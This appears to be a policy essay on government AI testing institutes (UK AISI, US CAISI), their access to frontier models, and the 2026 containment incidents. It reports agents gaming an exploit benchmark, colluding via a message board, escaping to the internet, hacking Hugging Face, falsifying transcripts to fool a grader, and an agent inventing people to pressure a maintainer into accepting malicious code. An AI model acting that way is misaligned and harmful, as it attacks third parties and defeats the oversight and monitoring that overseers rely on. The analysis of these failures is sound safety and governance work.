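AISI produced useful work within about a year. By the spring of 2024 it had tested a frontier model before its release. In May it reported that its agents ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools and work through a task by itself. Different teams can enter GAIA with the same underlying model, so a high ranking partly reflects skill at elicitation.

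Other countries may find this hard to copy. Britain started early, London already had many AI researchers because Google DeepMind is there, and few specialists are willing to take a large pay cut. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and others have formed similar institutes and have to recruit from the same small pool. AISI also closed only part of the expertise gap with the labs. It learned to measure what models can do, with help from outside groups such as ARC Evals, which later became METR, but never tried to learn how to build a frontier model. Still, the expertise argument requires every part of that gap to be out of reach, and AISI made a start on measurement within a year.

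### Testing Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the company said the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and had linked several flaws together into single attacks.

Only selected partners received the model, so almost nobody else could check Anthropic's claims about it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected the announcement was hype and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The complaint was reasonable, because a company that sells AI can benefit from a reputation for having the most powerful model, even when it is announcing a danger.

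AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received the model, and it published its results six days after Anthropic announced it. AISI had done most of the work earlier, using a method it described in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. Before a model arrives, its researchers write, review and approve each experiment, draft the report and set out the kinds of headline result they expect. They then connect the model, adjust the prompts and tools for it, run the tests and check the results. In 2024, AISI estimated that a quick, automated round would take one to two weeks. It may have published sooner this time because it started before the public announcement.

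The simpler kind of test is a "capture-the-flag" challenge. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system that has a weakness. The model has to find the weakness, break in and retrieve the flag. Software can score the attempt immediately by checking whether the model has the flag. AISI sorts its challenges into four levels, from those for people without technical training to those for experts. Its results for Mythos Preview average five runs, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run at the two lower levels and up to 50 million at the two higher ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed any challenge before April 2025.

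**A whole attack.** A high score on single challenges does not mean that a model can carry out a complete attack, in which it has to get many steps right. If an attack has 32 steps and each one independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of finishing is

*p*^32.

The chance is about 3% when *p* is 0.90 and about 27% when *p* is 0.96. Real steps are not independent, and a model can often retry one that fails. Even so, a small gain in reliability can turn an attacker who almost never finishes into one who finishes fairly often.

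AISI therefore also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking control of all of it. The model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The test showed that a full attack was possible, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often one would work. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

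AISI limited its claims about real networks. The simulation had no security staff watching for intruders and lacked defensive software that companies often run, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model could successfully attack a well-defended network. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure does not show whether it could attack the industrial part. The scores were still rising when the model reached its token limit, so an attacker with more money might have done better.

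AISI had been running hacking tests on models from several companies since 2023, which gave it a consistent basis for measuring how far Claude Mythos Preview had moved beyond the rest. It also stated the limits of its result, which a company promoting a new model has less reason to stress. It did not check Anthropic's most striking claim, about flaws in every major operating system and browser.

AISI uses the same measure to track how quickly models' hacking ability is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that forecast too. A lab would struggle to compile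 this record alone, because its rivals do not normally let it test their models before release.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Two months later Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed everything public about the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between two skills that people often treat as one: finding a weakness in software and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs both, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

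For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The size of the lead is quite uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as companies began to use the model. However, Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. In curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor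 flaw and raised four false alarms, and the leader of the volunteers who maintain it saw no sign that the model did better than older tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage at finding flaws probably lay in judging better which ones mattered and raising fewer false alarms, which can still save defenders a great deal of work.

Epoch AI's staff worked from published material, without a lab's privileged access, and reached a more precise conclusion than either Anthropic or the sceptics had offered. This counts against the idea that only insiders can judge a frontier model. But much of the published material came from organisations that did have access. The tests that contributed most to the 7-month lead included AISI's simulated attacks and a benchmark that Anthropic had built and run itself.

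The review also clarified that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May AISI tested what it called a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be chance, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in four, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

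Epoch AI attributes the Cooling Tower result to the version that the partners had. If so, AISI's April result almost certainly came from the weaker version. AISI's results for the stronger version appeared on 13 May, five weeks after private companies began using it. AISI could not have prevented this by being more skilled or faster, because a tester can only test the version that the lab provides.

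### Access on the labs' terms

AISI has no regulatory power, and no British law requires a lab to cooperate with it. Its access rests on the promises Sunak obtained in 2023 and on agreements it has since made with individual companies. Its tests also require more access than an ordinary user has. In *Early lessons*, AISI asked for a version of the model that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and the ability to train the model further on particular tasks. Without these, a tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model is unable to help or only unwilling. The difference matters because a criminal who later gets past the safeguards will have the model's full ability. AISI also asked for enough time and for regular talks with the lab's own testers.

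Accounts differ on how much the labs tell AISI. AISI advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times found that AISI's researchers get no information about how the top models are made. Both could be true if the labs share details of their safeguards and testing but not their training methods. In that case, AISI could discover that a model behaves dangerously but would struggle to work out why, or to predict whether the next model will do the same.

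Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave AISI access only afterwards, as Time magazine confirmed that August. PauseAI UK, a campaign group, organised a protest letter whose signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3, and signed a new research agreement with the institute in December. Embarrassment over Gemini 2.5 Pro may have contributed to these decisions, though Google DeepMind could have had other reasons.

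In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access to their latest models. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models are being tested (Narayan, 2026). The government has decent reasons for discretion, since the existence of an unreleased model is a commercial secret. But Parliament approves AISI's funding and could not find out whether the companies were keeping their promises.

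On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations did get access. The Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, described this as the first time AISI had not received a major model before launch, though Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to be an earlier case. The British government did not criticise Anthropic. A spokesperson told reporters that AISI was still working closely with the company and had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just the week before.

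A fuller explanation came out three weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies", and added that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic appears to have complied. In October, the administration dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

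Nobody involved suggested that AISI lacked the skill to test Mythos 5.1. It lost access because of a decision in Washington and regained permission because of another. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI and called the decision to end its access a "worrying precedent". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more such decisions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He wrote that any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "is unserious".

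Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued instead that an institute which depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law could require a test before a model is sold in Britain. That would have worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google wanted everyone to use. It would probably not have affected Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations at the time. Britain cannot force an American company to hand over a model that is not for sale in Britain, least of all against the American government's wishes.

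### Criticising the companies it depends on

A body that needs the labs' goodwill has a reason to go easy on them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), written for Parliament's magazine The House, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. A director who knows that the labs might supply the next model late, or in a weaker version, could soften a report without being threatened or asked.

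Some of AISI's habits fit this worry. It has found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, but its main public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, deliberately avoids comparing named models or companies. For example, AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another from six months earlier, but did not name either in its summary. Those names would help a hospital choose between suppliers. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and the companies concerned. Secrecy is often justified because criminals could use a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard until the lab repairs it, but that reason does not always justify withholding the company's name.

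The Mythos Preview evaluation is weak evidence for or against AISI's independence, because AISI found the model as formidable as Anthropic had suggested, and the company had no reason to resent that finding. A better test is how AISI handles a finding that embarrasses a lab that has just cooperated with it.

AISI faced that situation in September 2026, after OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. Within weeks, AISI published a blog post that named the company and the model and reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with software that other people will then install. In July, AISI had also reported that models cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations. The Next Web describes AISI as one of the most direct critics of how frontier agents behave, which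 is fair on this record.

The finding about GPT-6 Astra appeared after the model was on sale, when publicity could no longer delay the launch. AISI described the evaluation as new, so the timing may only reflect how long the evaluation took to build. Outsiders cannot tell whether that was the reason, and they cannot see the reports AISI never published.

The labs also have something to lose by shutting AISI out. AISI's Xander Davies told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back, so AISI is in effect giving them free security work that few others can do. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) factsheet likewise presents stronger safeguards as one of the main results of the testing. This gives a lab a selfish reason to put up with some criticism, at least while AISI's testers find things that its own staff miss, so AISI's expertise gives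 it some independence.

Dependence seems to affect how AISI publishes more than whether it looks for problems. AISI does criticize publicly, but it often leaves out names or waits until after the launch, which makes the criticism harder for customers and legislators to act on. Agreeing on a fixed deadline for publishing results before each test would remove some of the suspicion without any new law. A lab could still refuse to sign up, but it would have to do so before it knew what the testers would find.

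### The Engineering Playbook

In June 2026 AISI published a guide to how it works, which could help other governments learn skills that would otherwise stay with its staff. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* explains that serious testing needs a lot of supporting equipment and software that is "invisible, rarely documented", so each new team has to develop it from scratch.

The guide divides the work into five layers. "Evaluate" covers the software that sets a model a task and scores the result in a way that others can repeat. "Isolate" covers containing a model while it runs code that might do damage, with stricter containment for riskier work. "Connect" links to the labs' models and lets the institute record what its researchers send and control what they spend. "Run" is the researcher's workspace, with data and computing power, and "Scale" covers using a supercomputer to run the largest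 open-weight models. AISI links to its code where it can, and suggests that other organisations could use the layers as a plan for "building their own AISI".

An earlier release gives some reason to expect that people will use it. AISI released Inspect, the software at the centre of the "Evaluate" layer, for free in spring 2024. More than 240 people have since contributed, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own system, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and some other government institutes have adopted it too. In this area, a government office is supplying tools to the specialists, the opposite of what the expertise argument would predict.

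The playbook also gives some indication of how much of a tester's know-how is tacit. Like MacKenzie and Spinardi's weapons designers, AI testers rely on judgement as well as documents. They have to judge whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the tools around it were clumsy, and whether a surprising success was genuine or a form of cheating. A newcomer can learn from a guide to look for these things, and can search the detailed logs that Inspect keeps, but neither replaces the experience of having read thousands of logs. AISI calls the playbook a snapshot that it will have to keep updating.

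A new institute could still save a great deal of time by using AISI's playbook to copy its secure computers and recording systems, which take engineers many months to set up. It would then need to recruit a few experienced testers and find labs willing to give it their models. It should also treat the playbook's advice on containment as unfinished, because within months of publishing it, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken action against real people and organisations.

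## Two accidents in July 2026, one at a lab and one at a government institute

In July 2026 OpenAI and AISI each ran a hacking test in which AI agents attacked people and organisations outside the test. Both wanted to know how well a model could hack, so they had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests and relied on their own staff to keep the agents within bounds. The tests were similar enough to compare a leading lab with a skilled government team at a task where mistakes are dangerous.

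### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack and that the company's own staff detected it, largely with the help of AI. The staff did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

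OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's failure to notice that its agents were responsible among the main points of the account the company published on 26 August. According to that account, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own research computers. While investigating, staff found login details for Hugging Face accounts. On 20 July the two companies compared notes and saw that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public the next day.

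The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to attack a program through one particular weakness. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked that way, which left many agents with an impossible task. Those agents usually began looking for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

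OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents had improvised a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. Engineers rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they had found. They restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

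The responders on 27 June had the technical facts broadly right but misjudged how much those facts mattered. The leaders in charge of incident response learned only later how significant the message board was. Letting the run continue might have been reasonable with an older model that could do little with its discoveries. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that, after models escaped from earlier tests, people had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

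OpenAI already had a suitable safeguard in automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it used them mainly on agents that write code for its own staff. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved the monitors since the accident and now knows what to look for.

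In OpenAI's defence, this was the first known attack of its kind, and a government inspector who saw the same alarm on 27 June might well have let the run continue too. But an inspector would not have needed to understand the model better than OpenAI did to be useful. By 6 July the company knew that agents had taken over one of its internal systems, and it restarted the tests a day later on its own authority. If it had been required to report the takeover and explain why it was safe to resume, somebody would have had to write that reasoning down.

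### What three outsiders could reconstruct

OpenAI let two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, study the agents' behavior at its offices for six days. They took no payment and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly took part, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical.

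The outsiders also explained the motive differently. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had already worked out the answers illegitimately, and their reasoning shows that they expected, wrongly, that an automated marker would read their records and disqualify them. If this explanation is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the reason for the attack.

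This is good evidence that people outside a lab can understand such an event. OpenAI acknowledges that the outsiders' work informed its own analysis. The investigation was also fairly cheap. The investigators read the records using about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That amount is less than half a per cent of AISI's yearly funding.

But they needed OpenAI's records to do any of it. On their first, two-day visit, they had fewer than 300 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample like that tends to leave out agents that were doing something else. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, on 15 and 16 August (METR, 2026), OpenAI supplied a much more complete set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.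 They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

To check whether the new set of transcripts was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. They expanded and revised their report substantially after seeing the fuller records, so the same investigators, with the same skill, would have given a poorer account if they had stopped after the first visit.

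The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans for repairs. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues report that they note every removal important to their conclusions, including one about how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

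As a result, outsiders have explained the agents' decisions far better than they have explained the company's. The public has only OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. The Senate has opened its own investigation and can demand documents that outsiders invited into OpenAI's offices could only request.

The records had weaknesses too. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the marker. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. A competitor's model would have been safer, if OpenAI had been willing to let one read its records.

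A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, and suggested requiring it by law if companies would not offer it. METR had already made a milder request in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings.

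### AISI's accident two weeks later

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test, run from 25 to 28 July, that compared two simulated networks. Seven models made 122 attempts, and in 10 of these, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

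Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These figures are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere because the attempts were not independent. Some agents found accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind and continued from there.

The institute's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff responded well, ending every run and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so AISI took up to three days to notice it. The project's maintainer probably became suspicious before AISI did, because the agent had time to disguise its earlier activity after somebody challenged it in public.

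AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also mistakenly made some tasks look impossible, and seemingly impossible tasks had driven OpenAI's agents to cheat as well. AISI had less excuse than OpenAI for being surprised, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave. That disclosure had shown what one of the models in AISI's test could do with its safeguards off.

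AISI ran its own investigation, using software to search all the runs and having experts analyse them. It published its findings within about a week, judging by Willison (2026), which quoted its technical report on 5 August. AISI did not need permission to read its own records, whereas METR's staff had needed OpenAI's. AISI planned an independent review by METR but had not settled the scope when it published.

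An outside review would be useful, partly because the published accounts do not fit together well. AISI says one cause was that it had not specifically told the agent to limit its internet use. According to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, OpenAI maintains that both of its model's actions involved using the internet in ways the instructions had forbidden. Perhaps AISI was describing only the agent behind the worst attack, or the instructions differed between attempts. Each organisation also has an interest in what the instructions said, because that affects how blame is divided between the model and the test.

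In response, AISI promised tighter controls on internet access in its hacking simulations, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also began searching past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. AISI says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so, like OpenAI, it knew how to build a suitable safeguard but had not applied it to the work that turned out to need it most.

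AISI fared better in its accident than OpenAI did. Its agents failed in their most serious attempts, and AISI acted on its first alarm. But 122 attempts are far easier to watch than the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, and AISI admits that several cases were close calls that depended on an alert human, so these two accidents don't show that government teams are safer.

The two organisations made similar mistakes, and neither mistake had much to do with the labs' advantages in pay, computing power or knowledge of how to train a model. Both organisations had people who understood the models well, and both kept relying on a decision that had made sense for weaker ones. To avoid this, somebody has to check whether the old precautions are still enough each time a more capable model arrives. A regulator can require that check without knowing how to build a model. The people who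 caught the attacks on the receiving end, Hugging Face's security staff and the maintainer of a software project, did not work for a frontier lab.

### The repairs only OpenAI could make

The expertise argument is stronger when applied to the response to the accident. METR could explain the agents' behaviour, but only OpenAI could change its own computers, models and procedures. It blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and stopped all work on the research model five days later. In August it paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the pause covered models intended for release, and that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. The accident was only part of the reason, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in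 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of concern about hacking.

The repairs soon failed. On 20 September another research model, which was supposed to be working offline, reached a public chatbot on the internet. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Before the run, OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that this argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

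An alarm within 15 minutes shows that OpenAI had learned something since July, when its agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alarm led the company to the break-in. But the company had again relied on a barrier that a model could get past, this time after writing down its assumption.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools, though no regulator had ordered it to. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump suggested he planned no crackdown and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A supporter of the expertise argument can fairly say that a lab acted when the government would not, but OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start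 again.

Outsiders were also still finding problems. On the day OpenAI announced the pause, the evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The company also had not told the Australian government until September about an agent that got past restrictions on a public health statistics site in June.

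OpenAI's later changes were more thorough. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, the company moved its frontier training and evaluation into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges that those models found new ways out, which the company could then close before another agent used them. This is probably the best evidence in the episode for the labs' special expertise, because no outside body could have run that test without access to both OpenAI's strongest models and its internal network.

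OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The 35 seconds start when someone orders a stop, so the limit would have helped on 20 September, when the stop failed, but not on 27 June, when nobody ordered one.

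The other point in the labs' favour is that every additional organisation with a powerful model and its safeguards switched off is another place where an accident can happen. AISI's accident is the obvious example, and it was not the only one outside a lab. OpenAI disclosed a separate incident with its agents that followed from a misconfiguration at Irregular, a company that tests models for others. Suppose each tester had a 5% chance of a serious accident in a given year. With one tester, the chance of an accident that year would be 5%. With ten, the chance of at least one would be

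1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

This is a good reason to limit the number of testers and hold them to strict containment rules. It is a weaker reason to leave everything to the labs, because the risk also depends on how many agents each organisation runs and for how long. OpenAI's single experiment involved far more agents than AISI's. OpenAI does not conclude that everything should be left to the labs either. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, and cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stricter security across the industry.

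Some outside checks also create no new place for an accident. Wijk and colleagues worked in OpenAI's offices from the records of the research model behind most of the attack, without running the model itself. They found in those records a motive that OpenAI's own account had missed. Testing a model before release requires running it, but the tester can do that on the lab's computers if the lab's containment is better than the tester's own, though in July 2026 it was not obvious that OpenAI's containment was better.

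## The US testing centre and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their release. The government's own testing specialists, at CAISI, seem to have tested the models only days before, but by most accounts they had little influence on the decision. Britain's experience suggests that a government can hire people able to judge a frontier model, but the American case raises doubts about whether anyone in power will listen to them.

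### A small office with strong staff

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the same week as the Bletchley Park summit. It was put inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security threats such as hacking and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and be the industry's main contact in government. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, cites two people familiar with the centre who say it has continued to test frontier models as it did under Biden.

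Companies take part voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and other leading labs followed in the spring of 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI brought the total to five by May. That month the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described those three agreements, and gave no reason.

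CAISI has about $15 million to spend in 2026. Transformer reports that Congress provided $10 million and that the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government fund for modernising technology. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the annual figure as $10 million, probably because it leaves out the loan. On either figure, AISI has several times as much money, and it has more than three times as many staff. If Transformer was counting AISI's technical team, CAISI would have roughly 30 people.

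Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend. He also helped develop the now standard method of training models on human ratings of their answers, and founded the research centre that METR grew out of. His federal salary is far below what a lab would pay him.

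The centre's visible results are modest for such a team. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses found by AISI but none found by CAISI. The difference in size between the two bodies could explain this. CAISI may also have reported problems that the companies or the government preferred to keep private, so the documents are an incomplete guide to what its staff can do.

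### Setbacks in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer calls Burns highly respected and attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In early November CAISI still had no permanent head, and the head of NIST was also running it, according to the Associated Press.

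In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports on models. By August members of Congress were asking why. The halt was not complete, since in July AISI's blog listed its joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But CAISI has no power over companies or officials, so a good public report was probably its best way to influence them. Outsiders also lost the chance to check CAISI's work or notice when officials acted against it.

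In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who also works at the White House. Citing the news site The Information, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then the centre had been renamed to include "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

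People who follow the centre disagree about this change. Some told the Associated Press that its findings could now be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Both could be right, because a tester who reports to the White House is more likely to be present when officials decide about a model, but will find it harder to tell them that a model from a company they dislike is safe.

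### The order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April alarmed officials, and President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme with the labs. Under it, a lab can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold the government sets. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The lab and the government can then choose together which partners get early access. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

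An earlier draft, from May, would have allowed 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft also left the Commerce Department out of the consultations.

The signed order still gives the Commerce Department a minor role. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, runs the classified tests and decides which models qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency design the scheme and only have to consult Commerce, through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, the only office in Washington whose main job is to test frontier models.

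There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because the order is about hacking and the NSA employs some of the world's best hackers. It can also test a model against secrets that CAISI's staff may never see. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead evaluation because the government has already built its capacity for testing models there. Skill in hacking is also different from skill in drawing out what a model can do, and the NSA's results stay secret.

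### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and long before the deadline for agencies to prepare the voluntary scheme. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to anyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, without finding a universal jailbreak.

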